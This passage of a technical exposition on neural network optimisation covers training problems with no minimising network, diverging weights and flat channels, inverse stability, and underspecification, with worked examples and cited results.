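The squared error is 1/k² + 4/k² = 5/k², which tends to 0. At k = 100 it is 0.0005, and the largest weight is 201.

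Suppose some network of this size had zero error. The labels (2, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1) do not lie on a line, so the map from the two hidden neurons to the two outputs must be invertible, and we can recover each hidden neuron's value from the labels. On the first five examples, only the first coordinate of the label varies, so each neuron's values are a constant plus a fixed multiple of 2, 1, 0, −2, −4. These numbers fall in steps of 1, 1, 2 and 2.

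If the multiple is not zero, the neuron's value changes at every step. The inputs at which a ReLU neuron is zero are neighbours at one end of the row, so this neuron can be zero at no more than one of the five inputs. It is therefore active and linear across at least four consecutive inputs, so at least three consecutive steps must be equal. No three consecutive steps among 1, 1, 2 and 2 are equal, so the multiple must be zero for both neurons. The network then gives the same prediction on all five examples, which contradicts the labels.

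A third neuron, ReLU(x₂), solves the problem. The outputs ReLU(−x₁) − 2 ReLU(x₁) + 2 ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₂) fit all six examples.

Le and colleagues proved that this failure does not occur for one hidden layer and any number of outputs when we measure the uniform distance on a cube, because the image is then closed. The two results are compatible because the networks above do not converge uniformly. For large k, the first output is −4 at (2, 0) but close to −6 just above it, so a jump forms along the line x₂ = 0. The training set has no inputs just above the line, so the jump does not affect the loss.

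For tanh, the labels for which no best network exists can fill a region of positive volume. Lim and colleagues could not determine whether this can also happen for ReLU. The theorem of Le and colleagues rules it out for one hidden layer and one output, but the question appears to be open for several outputs and for more hidden layers. In November 2026 Martinet and Bungert called existence for finite training sets a natural question to follow their counterexample with two hidden layers. At some inputs, their networks approach the limit but never equal it, unlike Lindsey's. This does not settle the question, because another network of the same size might match the limit on a finite training set.

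### Sparse networks and triangular factors

A network's sparsity pattern specifies which weights are fixed at zero. Without activations and biases, a two-layer network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ would compute W₂W₁x. Le and colleagues proved that if the products W₂W₁ allowed by a pattern do not form a closed set, then for some finite training set, no ReLU network with that pattern minimises the training loss. The result holds for any number of layers.

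The main example requires W₁ to be upper triangular, with zeros below the diagonal, and W₂ to be lower triangular, with zeros above it. With two inputs and two outputs, the matrix with rows (ε, 1) and (1, 0) equals W₂W₁ for any nonzero ε if W₂ has rows (1, 0) and (1/ε, 1) and W₁ has rows (ε, 1) and (0, −1/ε).

As ε tends to 0, this product tends to the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps two numbers. The swap matrix has no such factorisation. In a product of this form, the top-left entry is the product of the two factors' top-left entries. The swap matrix has 0 in that position, so one of the factors would need a top-left entry of 0. That would make the first row or first column of the product zero, but the swap matrix has no zero row or column.

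The factors above contain entries of size 1/ε, and rescaling cannot keep them bounded as ε approaches 0. Let the lower factor have rows (a, 0) and (b, c), and let the upper factor have rows (d, e) and (0, f). Multiplying the factors gives ad = ε, ae = 1 and bd = 1, so be = 1/ε. At least one of b and e must then have size at least 1/√ε, which is 100 for ε = 0.0001.

For the ReLU network with this pattern, three examples are enough to rule out a best network. Let the inputs be (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let each label be the input with its two entries swapped. For ε between 0 and 1, the network with

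h₁ = ReLU(εx₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU((1 − x₂)/ε)

and outputs h₁ and h₁/ε + h₂ − 1/ε makes only one error. Its first output at (1, 0) is ε instead of 0, so the squared loss is ε².

Zero loss is impossible because, under this pattern, the first output can depend only on h₁, and h₂ can depend only on x₂. The first output must equal 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1), so the weight from h₁ to the first output is nonzero, and h₁ takes the same value at (0, 0) and (1, 0). h₂ also takes the same value at these two inputs because they share the same x₂. The second output must therefore be the same at both, but the labels require 0 and 1. The general proof by Le and colleagues uses a grid of 9,409 inputs for this architecture.

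An experiment tested the effect on training, using a triangular network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 100 outputs. The target was to reverse the order of the inputs, which this network can approximate but not compute exactly. Training used stochastic gradient descent on 100,000 random examples, with and without weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. Weight decay kept the weights from diverging, but the training loss was lower without it.

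The set of matrix products must be closed for a best network to exist, but this condition is not sufficient. The network in the six-point example has no fixed zeros, so its products W₂W₁ include all two-by-two matrices, which form a closed set. Yet the network has no minimiser for the labels in that example.

Le and colleagues showed that an algorithm can always decide whether the products for a given pattern form a closed set. The algorithm uses quantifier elimination, a general method for deciding whether statements about polynomial equations and inequalities are true. Its running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of weights. The program they used gave an answer for the triangular pattern with two-by-two matrices but did not finish for three-by-three ones.

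For networks with one hidden layer, they also gave a much faster test that checks for parts of a pattern resembling the triangular one. It can miss bad patterns but never flags a good one. They applied it to random patterns for two 100-by-100 matrices, and it flagged most of them when at most 20% of the entries in each matrix could be nonzero.

### The comparison with tensors

The same loss of closedness occurs when approximating tensors by tensors of low rank. A tensor of order three is an array of numbers with three indices. It has rank one if it is nonzero and its entries are products uᵢvⱼwₖ. In general, its rank is the smallest number of rank-one tensors that add up to it. This loss of closedness does not occur for matrices, which are tensors of order two. The matrices of rank at most r form a closed set, so every matrix has a best approximation of rank at most r.

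Vin de Silva and Lek-Heng Lim showed in 2008 that a tensor of order three or higher may not have a best approximation of a given rank, even rank two. Lim and colleagues add that this can happen with positive probability for real tensors, as it does for tanh networks.

For some networks, the comparison with tensors is exact. Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer, one output, no biases and the activation tᵈ. The functions that r neurons can compute correspond to the symmetric tensors of order d and rank at most r. With d = 3 and two inputs, for example, two neurons can compute

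(n/3)·((x₁ + x₂/n)³ − x₁³) = x₁²x₂ + x₁x₂²/n + x₂³/(3n²),

which tends to x₁²x₂ as n grows. This is another difference quotient, and two neurons cannot compute its limit. Since every real number has a real cube root, two neurons always compute u³ + v³ for some linear functions u and v of the inputs. This equals (u + v)(u² − uv + v²), and the second factor is zero only where u and v both are. The sum therefore vanishes on a single line through the origin, unless it is zero everywhere. But x₁²x₂ vanishes on two lines, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.

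Four examples are enough to give a training problem with no minimiser. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), with labels 0, 0, 1 and −1, which are the values of x₁²x₂. The networks above fit these labels in the limit, but an exact fit is impossible because it would have to equal x₁²x₂ everywhere. The difference between the two functions would vanish on four lines through the origin, and a nonzero cubic of this kind vanishes on at most three.

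A best network always exists if there are enough neurons. Once the network can compute every polynomial of the given form, the set of outputs it can produce on any training set is a linear subspace, which is closed. Arjevani and colleagues call such a network "filling". For two inputs and degree d, this takes d neurons, so three are enough in the cubic case. Their general upper bound for cubic networks with ten inputs is 44 neurons.

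### Cubic activation and affine targets

A network with one input and a bias on each hidden neuron is closely related to these two-input networks, since (wx + b)³ is a cubic in x and the constant input 1. Setting x₁ = 1 and x₂ = x in the example above turns its limit, x₁²x₂, into x. *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova, July 2026) determines exactly how many neurons are required to represent such a target. It covers the activation tᵈ and any target αx + β with α ≠ 0, with the squared error integrated over an interval. The infimum is 0 for every width, and a network attains it if and only if it has at least d hidden neurons. With fewer, the weights tend to infinity whenever the loss tends to 0.

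At least d neurons are necessary. Each neuron with nonzero incoming weight w can be written as A(x + p)ᵈ, where p = b/w, and a neuron with w = 0 only adds a constant. The powers xᵈ, …, x² cancel only if the sum of Aᵢpᵢʲ over the neurons with nonzero w is zero for each j = 0, 1, …, d − 2. If there are at most d − 1 different values of p, these d − 1 equations force the coefficients A for each value of p to add up to zero. These neurons then cancel completely, leaving only a constant.

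With d = 3, three neurons are enough to compute x exactly:

((x + 1)³ + (x − 1)³ − 2x³)/6 = x.

The same condition applies to a finite training set if the labels lie on a sloping line and there are at least d + 1 distinct inputs, because a polynomial of degree at most d that meets a line at d + 1 points is that line. With fewer inputs, a narrower network may be enough. For example, a single cubic neuron fits the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels −1, 0 and 1, since x³ = x at all three. If we add the input 2 with label 2, the loss has no minimiser among networks with one or two neurons. On these four examples, the single-neuron network ((x + b)³ − b³)/(3b²) has a squared loss of about 0.0018 at b = 100, and the loss tends to 0 as b grows.

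Ibragimov and colleagues also classified all critical points (weights where the gradient of the loss is zero) for the cubic activation. A critical point is a global minimiser exactly when the neurons with nonzero incoming and outgoing weights have at least three different ratios b/w. All other critical points are saddle points or local minima that are not global, and none is a local maximum. No critical point has exactly two different ratios.

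Local minima can exist even when there is no global minimiser. For the target x on the interval from −1 to 1, the single-neuron network 1.4x³ is a local minimum with loss 8/75, or about 0.107. Training can therefore converge to this network with bounded weights, even though other single-neuron networks have losses arbitrarily close to 0.

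## Recognising training that has no minimiser to reach

Someone watching a training run has to judge from the loss and the weights whether a minimiser exists. If none exists, the weights must grow without limit as the loss approaches its infimum. But weights also grow for other reasons, so growth alone does not show that there is no minimiser.

### Why the weights must grow

If the loss is a continuous function of finitely many weights and has no minimiser, then the norm of the weights tends to infinity along every minimising sequence. Otherwise, infinitely many members of some minimising sequence would lie in one closed ball. A subsequence would then converge to a minimiser, as in the proof of the basic existence theorem, contradicting the assumption. The proof does not depend on how the sequence is generated, so the result applies to every algorithm that drives the loss to its infimum.

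Petersen and colleagues proved a version for growing training sets. Suppose no network is a best approximation, in L², to the function that gives the average label at each input. Then networks that nearly minimise the squared loss on n random examples have weights that tend to infinity in probability as n grows. This can happen even if each training set has a minimiser. For example, suppose a ReLU network with two hidden neurons has to fit a step on inputs spaced 2/n apart. To rise from 0 to 1 between neighbouring inputs, it needs a slope of at least n/2. If no weight exceeds M in absolute value, the slope is at most 2M², so M must be at least √n/2, which is 500 for a million examples.

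The converse of the theorem is false, because the weights can grow without bound even when a minimiser exists. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, by the gradient times a number called the step size. As the step size tends to zero, it becomes gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously against the gradient at a speed equal to its size. The loss x²/(1 + x⁴) has its minimiser at 0 but decreases for x > 1. Gradient flow from x = 2 therefore moves right forever, and the loss tends to its minimum value without reaching it.

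Networks can behave the same way. The ramp n·ReLU(x) − n·ReLU(x − 1/n²) rises by only 1/n, so as n grows these ramps converge uniformly to the zero function, which a network with all weights zero computes. But each ramp has slope n where it rises, so any two-neuron network that computes it needs a weight of at least √(n/2) in magnitude.

Nor do bounded weights show that a minimiser exists, as the local minimum 1.4x³ in the previous section illustrates.

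### Classification with separable data

Minimisers are most often missing in classification. A model with one weight w, trained on a single example with input 1 and label +1, has logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ʷ), where log is the natural logarithm. The loss falls towards zero as w grows but never reaches it, so no value of w minimises it. At w = 10 the loss is about 0.000045. Gradient flow from w = 0 satisfies w + eʷ = t + 1 at time t, so w grows roughly like log t. It reaches 10 at t ≈ 22,000 and 20 only at t ≈ 485 million.

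Suppose a linear model has several weights and is trained on examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, each +1 or −1. The data are linearly separable if some vector v satisfies yᵢ v·xᵢ > 0 for every i. The logistic loss then approaches zero as the weights grow along v, but no finite weights make it zero. The loss also has no critical point, because moving in the direction v always lowers it. Cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to several classes, behaves the same way.

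A minimiser can also be missing when the data are not separable. Suppose the input (1, 0) has label +1, while (0, 1) appears twice, once with each label. The best value of the second weight is 0, which leaves a loss of 2 log 2, or about 1.39, on the two examples with input (0, 1). The loss on the first example approaches 0 only as the first weight goes to infinity, so the infimum of the total loss is 2 log 2 and no weights attain it.

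Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, determined how the weights diverge. For separable data, losses with an exponential tail and a small enough step size, they proved that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest vector with yᵢ ŵ·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every example. The remainder ρ(t) is bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. The direction of the weights therefore converges to that of ŵ, which maximises the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Late in training, the examples nearest the boundary, which determine ŵ, contribute almost all of the gradient, because each example's contribution shrinks exponentially with yᵢ w·xᵢ.

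We can solve one case exactly. Let the inputs be (2, 0) and (0, 1), both with label +1, and the loss be the exponential loss e^(−2w₁) + e^(−w₂). Gradient flow from zero gives w₁ = ½ log(1 + 4t) and w₂ = log(1 + t), while ŵ = (½, 1).

| Time t | w₁ | w₂ | w₁/w₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.00 | 4.62 | 0.65 | 0.012 |
| 10⁶ | 7.60 | 13.82 | 0.55 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10¹² | 14.51 | 27.63 | 0.53 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² |

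The predicted class is the sign of w·x, which does not change when we multiply w by a positive number. The classifier therefore depends only on the ratio w₁/w₂, which converges to ½ even though the weights themselves do not converge. This convergence is slow. The new input (1, −0.6) gets the class +1 at t = 100 and −1 at t = 10⁶, although both training examples are classified correctly throughout and the loss is already small at t = 100. Soudry and colleagues showed that the loss falls like 1/t, while for almost all datasets the error in the direction of w falls only like 1/log t.

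Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of the last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5 and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theorem for linear models explains how the loss can rise while the error rate falls. If the model misclassifies an example, larger weights increase its confidence in the wrong class. When yᵢ w·xᵢ = −1, the logistic loss is 1.31, and multiplying the weights by ten raises it to 10. Soudry and colleagues therefore recommend using the held-out error rate rather than the held-out loss to decide when to stop training.

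The limiting direction also depends on the algorithm. In one of their experiments, a model trained with Adam, which scales the step separately for each weight, classified all training examples correctly, but the direction of its weights did not converge to that of ŵ.

### Regression runs that diverge

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts linear regression, which always has finite minimisers, with separable classification, where only the limiting direction is meaningful. But regression with a neural network may have no minimiser, as the previous two sections showed.

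Gallon and colleagues studied what gradient methods do in such cases. Their strongest result concerns ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer of at least two neurons, and a target that jumps from 0 to 1 in the middle of an interval. The infimum of the loss is 0, but they proved that every critical point has a loss above a fixed ε > 0. Any gradient flow that starts with a loss below ε must therefore diverge, because the loss never rises along the flow and a flow that does not diverge converges to a critical point. *Existence, uniqueness, and convergence rates for gradient flows* (Eberle, Jentzen and colleagues, 2023) proves this convergence for shallow ReLU networks when the target and input density are piecewise polynomial.

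A simplified version shows how fast the weights may grow. Suppose training adjusts only the slope s of a ramp that approximates the step, with squared error 1/(3s). Gradient flow then increases s at the rate 1/(3s²), so s grows like the cube root of training time t. At t = 1,000,000, the slope is about 100 and the error is about 0.003.

For tanh, softplus and several other smooth activations, Gallon and colleagues proved that gradient flow and gradient descent diverge on a certain polynomial target if the loss tends to its infimum. This result is weaker because it does not establish when the loss tends to its infimum. They also point out that convergence proofs for gradient methods usually assume bounded weights. If the weights diverge, it is harder to choose a step size small enough for gradient descent to stay close to gradient flow.

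Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025), in *SAD Neural Networks*, proved that under gradient flow, for a wide class of networks of any depth, either the weights converge to a critical point or their norm tends to infinity while the loss converges to one of finitely many values. The weights therefore cannot stay bounded without converging. The result requires the activation, loss and target to be "definable" and differentiable, with gradients that do not change too abruptly. Definability excludes functions that oscillate forever, such as sin x, but allows the usual smooth activations.

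The loss has only finitely many limiting values. The lowest is the infimum, and the next lies some distance ε above it. Once the loss along a flow falls below the infimum plus ε, it must converge to the infimum. If no minimiser exists, the weights then diverge.

Kranz and colleagues applied this to polynomial targets of degree two or more. The activation must be analytic and grow at most linearly, like tanh, softplus or GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU). One hidden layer must be wide enough. For a quadratic target with one output, that means at least 2 neurons with one input and 56 with ten inputs. The layers before it must be at least as wide as the input, and those after it at least as wide as the output. There must also be enough training examples, in general position.

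The infimum of the loss is then 0, but no network attains it. With one input, definability limits how often the network's function can cross the polynomial, and the limit is the same for all weights. A network that agreed with the polynomial at more points than this limit allows would have to equal it everywhere, which is impossible because the polynomial grows faster than linearly. The theorem does not give values for ε or the number of examples.

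Their experiments fitted polynomials in one, two and four variables using networks with three hidden layers, with twenty random starts for each of five activations. The norm of the weights grew as the loss approached zero, even though the runs did not start from a low loss. It also grew when networks approximated solutions of the heat and Black–Scholes equations and when they classified handwritten digits. These runs agree with the theory, but a finite run cannot prove divergence. The digit classifier also used the cross-entropy loss, which makes weights grow anyway once a network separates the classes.

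The theorems of Kranz and colleagues cover gradient flow, but not gradient descent or stochastic gradient descent. They also do not cover ReLU networks, which do have minimisers for polynomial targets when they have one hidden layer. Weight decay prevents the divergence.

### Flat channels

Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, identified which weights diverge in many regression runs. In what they call a channel to infinity, the input weights w₁ and w₂ of two neurons become equal, while their output weights a₁ and a₂ tend to plus and minus infinity. The pair's joint contribution to the output converges:

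a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) → cσ(w·x) + (v·x)σ′(w·x).

Here w is the common limit of w₁ and w₂, c is the limit of a₁ + a₂, and v is the limit of (a₁ − a₂)(w₁ − w₂)/2. Training has produced the difference quotient from the section on target functions. The last term is a gated linear unit, which is a linear function multiplied by a gate. For softplus, the gate is the logistic function, which lies between 0 and 1.

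The limit can be a good description even when the weights are not enormous. For example, two tanh units with a single shared input x, input weights 1.01 and 0.99, and output weights 50 and −50 together compute nearly x(1 − tanh²x), with an error of about 0.00001 at x = 1.

To find out how common channels are, Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 small networks from random starts. The targets were a logarithm of a polynomial and random functions of varying roughness. They counted a run as a channel if it met three criteria:

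- The norm of the weights exceeded 1,000.
- The cosine of the angle between the two neurons' input weights was within 0.001 of 1.
- More than 90% of the weight updates lay in the directions that belong to the channel.

In the experiments, the probability of reaching a channel was substantial on every dataset and higher for rougher targets. In networks with three hidden layers, channels appeared in every layer. The losses in channels were similar to those at finite local minima.

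A channel therefore does not prove that no global minimiser exists, because it may lead only to a local minimum at infinity while a better network with finite weights exists. In one example with two neurons, however, Martinelli and colleagues found that the best solution was at the end of a channel.

Training moves extremely slowly along a channel. If ε is half the distance between the input weights, the output weights grow like 1/ε and the loss exceeds its limit by an amount roughly proportional to ε². The slope along the channel therefore shrinks like ε³. Under gradient flow, the output weights then grow only like the fourth root of training time, so making them ten times larger takes about 10,000 times as long. Even in small networks, Martinelli and colleagues never reached values of 1/ε above a few hundred by following gradient flow with reasonable computing time.

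Gradient descent stops even earlier, because the loss curves more sharply across the channel as it flattens along it. On the function λx²/2, a step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, so the steps become unstable when λ exceeds 2/η. The largest curvature in a channel grows like 1/ε², so gradient descent stalls when ε is roughly proportional to √η, at a point that is easy to mistake for a flat minimum with finite weights.

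### Telling the causes apart

The typical sign of a missing minimiser in regression is a slowly falling loss together with large weights that nearly cancel. In the tanh example above, the output weights add up to 0 but their absolute values add up to 100. In classification the weights need not cancel, so it is more useful to check whether their direction settles as their norm grows.

A step size that is too large also makes weights grow. On the loss w², gradient descent with step size 1.1 multiplies w by −1.2 at every step, so w alternates in sign and the loss grows by 44% each time. With step size 0.1, w converges to 0. To test for this cause, we can repeat the run with a smaller step size and enough extra steps to keep the total training time (step size times number of steps) the same.

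| Cause | Loss | Weights | With a smaller step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size too large | oscillates or rises | grow, often alternating in sign | stop growing |
| Separable classification | falls towards 0 | norm grows like log t, direction settles | still grow |
| Flat channel | falls ever more slowly | two neurons merge, output weights grow with opposite signs | get further before stalling |
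| Distant minimiser | falls, then levels off | grow for a long time, then stop | eventually stop at the same place |

A training run whose loss oscillates may still have no minimiser to reach. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) shows that on separable data, the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest margin for any constant step size, even one too large for the loss to fall steadily.

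The distant minimiser in the last row is harder to rule out. The loss for fitting the model 0.001w to the label 1 has its minimiser at w = 1,000. Gradient flow from zero gives w = 1,000(1 − e^(−0.000002t)), so at t = 100,000 the weight is only about 181 and still rising.

Martinelli and colleagues used a faster test for a suspected channel. They halved the distance between the two neurons' input weights and doubled the difference between their output weights, keeping the average of the input weights and the sum of the output weights fixed. They then resumed training, and repeated the procedure several times. In a channel, the loss keeps falling and c, v and w settle. If the best distance between the neurons is positive, training should instead move them apart again. This test can provide evidence of a minimum at infinity, but only a proof can show that no finite network does better.

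### Does early stopping make the question irrelevant?

Every real training run stops after finitely many steps, with finite weights. If we only need a low loss, it does not matter whether a minimiser exists, because a minimising sequence comes as close to the infimum as we like. Existence also matters little for a channel, where the pair of neurons closely approximates its limiting function long before the weights become extreme.

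But other results can depend on when training stops. In separable classification, the predicted classes eventually settle, except on the limiting boundary, but the predicted probabilities tend to 0 or 1. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied noisy labels with at least as many features as examples, which makes the training data separable although the population is not. They proved that with a well-chosen stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows. If training continues forever, the expected logistic loss on new examples tends to infinity and the error in the probabilities stays above a positive constant.

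The class predictions can also be less accurate. For some of these problems, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an error rate above the lowest possible one by at least a constant times 1/√(log n). Starting from a thousand examples, halving this bound takes a trillion. Early stopping needs far fewer examples, because the number it requires grows only polynomially with the desired accuracy.

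These results seem to conflict with the CIFAR-10 experiment, where the error rate kept falling long after the training loss was small. Label noise may explain the difference. A larger margin can help when the inputs mostly determine the labels, but when the labels are noisy, a classifier that fits all of them also fits the noise.

Early stopping also requires a stopping time, and the one in the theorem of Wu and colleagues depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice. They also showed that stopping after t steps of size η has roughly the same effect as a penalty of strength 1/(ηt) on the squared weights. The stopping time is therefore part of the problem's definition, and readers need it to reproduce the result.

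In regression, predictions away from the training inputs may also keep changing. For instance, in the six-example network of the previous section, how steeply the predictions jump beside a training input depends on when training stops.

Large cancelling weights also magnify rounding errors. As n grows, the network n(tanh(x + 1/n) − tanh x) approaches 1 − tanh²x, which never exceeds 1. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers between 0.5 and 1 by up to 0.00000003. With n = 10 million, rounding each tanh value in that range can therefore change the output by up to 0.3. In exact arithmetic, the network would be closer to its limit at n = 10 million than at n = 100, but in 32-bit arithmetic it can be much further away.

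## Checking whether the best network is unique

If a training problem has a best network, it usually has many. These networks can differ in their weights, in the functions they compute, or even in their predictions on the training inputs.

| What differs | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Function | ReLU(x) and ½ ReLU(2x) |
| Function | Predictions on the training inputs | ReLU(x) and ReLU(x) + 5 ReLU(x − 1), on the inputs 0 and 1 |
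| Predictions on the training inputs | Loss | (1, 0) and (0, 1), for a ReLU(wx) on the inputs −1 and 1 with labels (1, 1) |

### Different weights for the same function

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Ten different neurons can therefore appear in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. With tanh, we can also reverse the signs of a neuron's bias and its incoming and outgoing weights, because tanh(−t) = −tanh t. This raises the number of equivalent settings to about 3.7 billion. With ReLU there are infinitely many, since we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

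Some coincidences are harder to spot. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, two opposite neurons can compute a linear function, and several such pairs can cancel. Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, use the vectors (1, −½), (−1, −½) and (0, 1), which sum to zero. If three neurons have these incoming weights and outgoing weight 1, and three more have the opposite incoming weights and outgoing weight −1, the six together compute the zero function, although none of them is zero on its own.

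These differences matter only to someone who works with the weights. For example, a₁ ReLU(w₁x) + a₂ ReLU(w₂x) computes |x| if a₁ = a₂ = 1 and (w₁, w₂) is either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Averaging the two settings gives w₁ = w₂ = 0, so the network computes 0. On the inputs −1 and 1 with labels 1 and 1, both settings have loss 0 but their average has loss 2, so the loss is not convex in the weights.

Equivalent weights can also train differently. For the network a ReLU(wx) at x = 1, a small gradient step changes the prediction in proportion to a² + w². That sum is 2 for a = w = 1 and about 10,000 for a = 0.01 and w = 100. The same step size therefore moves the prediction about 5,000 times as far with the second pair of weights.

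### Similar functions with distant weights

Similar weights compute similar functions on any bounded set of inputs, because the realisation map is continuous. Inverse stability is the converse. It requires that if a function g is close to the function f_Γ that the weights Γ compute, then some weights Φ close to Γ compute g. Berner and colleagues express this with two positive constants s and α:

|Φ − Γ| ≤ s‖g − f_Γ‖^α,

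where |Φ − Γ| is the largest difference between corresponding weights. Only one suitable Φ has to exist, so it does not matter if other weights for g are far away.

Petersen and colleagues proved that inverse stability fails in the uniform distance if the first hidden layer has at least three neurons and the activation has bounded slope and is not affine. They constructed functions that tend uniformly to zero but whose slopes grow without bound, like the ramps of slope n and height 1/n in the previous section. If a network has L layers, counting the output layer, and no entry of its weight matrices exceeds M in absolute value, its slope is at most a constant times M^L. The largest weight in any network that computes these functions must therefore tend to infinity in absolute value, although a network with all weights zero computes their limit.

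A network can therefore have nearly the lowest possible loss while its weights are far from optimal. Petersen and colleagues point out that gradient descent may then converge slowly, because a small error leads to small steps and the weights still have to change a lot.

Without inverse stability, training can also stop at weights that no small change improves, even though arbitrarily similar functions have a lower loss. Berner and colleagues give an example with one neuron, c ReLU(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂). The input (0, ½) has label 0 and the input (½, 0) has label 1. With a = (−1, 0) and c = 0, the network predicts 0 everywhere, so its mean squared error is ½. If each weight changes by less than ½, a₁ stays negative and the prediction at (½, 0) stays 0, so the error cannot fall. But the function 0.1 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is close to zero near the origin and has an error of about 0.451. With a smaller positive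 number in place of 0.1, the function is even closer to zero and its error is still below ½.

### Conditions that restore inverse stability

To exclude steep functions of tiny height, Berner and colleagues measured the distance between two functions by the largest difference between their slopes. They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases. Inverse stability can still fail in this distance, so they imposed three conditions:

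- **Balance.** The largest incoming weight of each neuron has the same absolute value as its largest outgoing weight. A neuron with incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 0 violates this condition. It computes the zero function, which is close to 0.01 ReLU(x₂), but a neuron computing 0.01 ReLU(x₂) must have incoming weights of the form (0, w), so one weight has to change by 1.
- **No repeated directions.** No two neurons have nonzero incoming weights that point in the same direction. For example, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₁) is close to 2 ReLU(x₁) + 0.01 ReLU(x₂), but one of the two neurons would have to turn towards x₂, which also changes a weight by at least 1.
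- **Positive last weights.** The last two incoming weights of every neuron are positive. Two neurons then never point in opposite directions, whether they belong to the same network or to the two networks we are comparing.

Incoming weights that point in opposite directions in two different networks can cause problems even if neither network causes them on its own. Suppose one network has incoming weights (k, k, 1/k), (−k, k, 1/k) and (0, −√2k, 1/(√2k)), with outgoing weights k, k and √2k, and another has the opposite incoming weights and the same outgoing ones. The two functions differ by exactly 3x₃ however large k is, but Berner and colleagues proved that any weights computing the function of one network are at least k away from the weights of the other.

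Under the three conditions, they proved that some weights Φ for g satisfy |Φ − Γ| ≤ 4√d, where d is the largest difference between the slopes. If the slopes differ by at most 0.0001, g has weights within 0.04 of Γ. A local minimum in the weights is therefore a local minimum among the functions. If no change of up to r in each weight lowers the loss, then no function in the restricted class whose slopes differ by at most r²/16 has a lower loss.

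Unlike balancing the neurons and merging those with the same direction, requiring positive weights limits which functions a network can compute. Berner and colleagues compensate by adding two constant inputs, 1 and −1, and one hidden neuron. The enlarged network can compute every function the original could compute with biases.

However, the bound compares slopes over the whole enlarged input space, including values of the added inputs that never occur. When these inputs are 1 and −1, a neuron depends only on the difference between its last two weights, so different weights can still give the same predictions on real data. The theorem also does not cover deeper networks, where each ReLU layer can discard information from the previous layer.

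### Different functions that fit the same data

ReLU(x) and ReLU(x) + 5 ReLU(x − 1) both pass through the training points (0, 0) and (1, 1), but at x = 2 they predict 2 and 7. If we replace 5 with any number c, the second network still fits both points and predicts 2 + c at x = 2. So a network with zero training loss can predict any number at x = 2.

In least squares, any two minimisers differ by a vector v with Xv = 0. All minimisers therefore make the same prediction at a new input z exactly when z·v = 0 for every such v, which means that z is a linear combination of the training inputs. For example, suppose the training inputs are (1, 1) and (2, 2), with labels 1 and 2. All weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit these labels and predict 3 at (3, 3). But at (1, 0) the prediction is w₁, which can be any number. The solution with the smallest norm predicts ½ there, but it fits the training data no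 better than the others.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that testing on held-out examples often does not reveal the right function. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training set. These models may behave differently on other data.

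One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. The number of infected people, I, changes at the rate (βS/N − 1/D)I, where S of the N people are still susceptible, β is the transmission rate and D is how long an infected person stays infectious. Early on, S is almost equal to N, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Case counts from this period therefore say little about β and D separately. If nearly everyone is susceptible at first, the share infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD. This share varies greatly between pairs with the same early growth:

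| β (per day) | D (days) | Early growth rate | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.2 | 48% |

In simulations of an epidemic model, D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values for the transmission rate and the average infectious period, D, that fitted the early data equally well but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The starting value of D determined which pair training returned. Exact data would in principle distinguish the pairs, because the number of susceptible people, S, falls slightly from the start. But the differences in loss are tiny, and a near-tie can leave the result dependent on the starting value, just as an exact tie can.

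In a second example, D'Amour and colleagues used genetic data from the UK Biobank to predict pressure inside the eye. Many genetic variants occur in clusters that are nearly always found together, so a linear model can use any variant in a cluster to represent the whole cluster. They built 1,000 models with different choices of representatives. The models performed similarly on held-out data from the mostly British training population, but their performance varied much more on people classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, so a model's rank in one group was a poor guide to its rank in the other.

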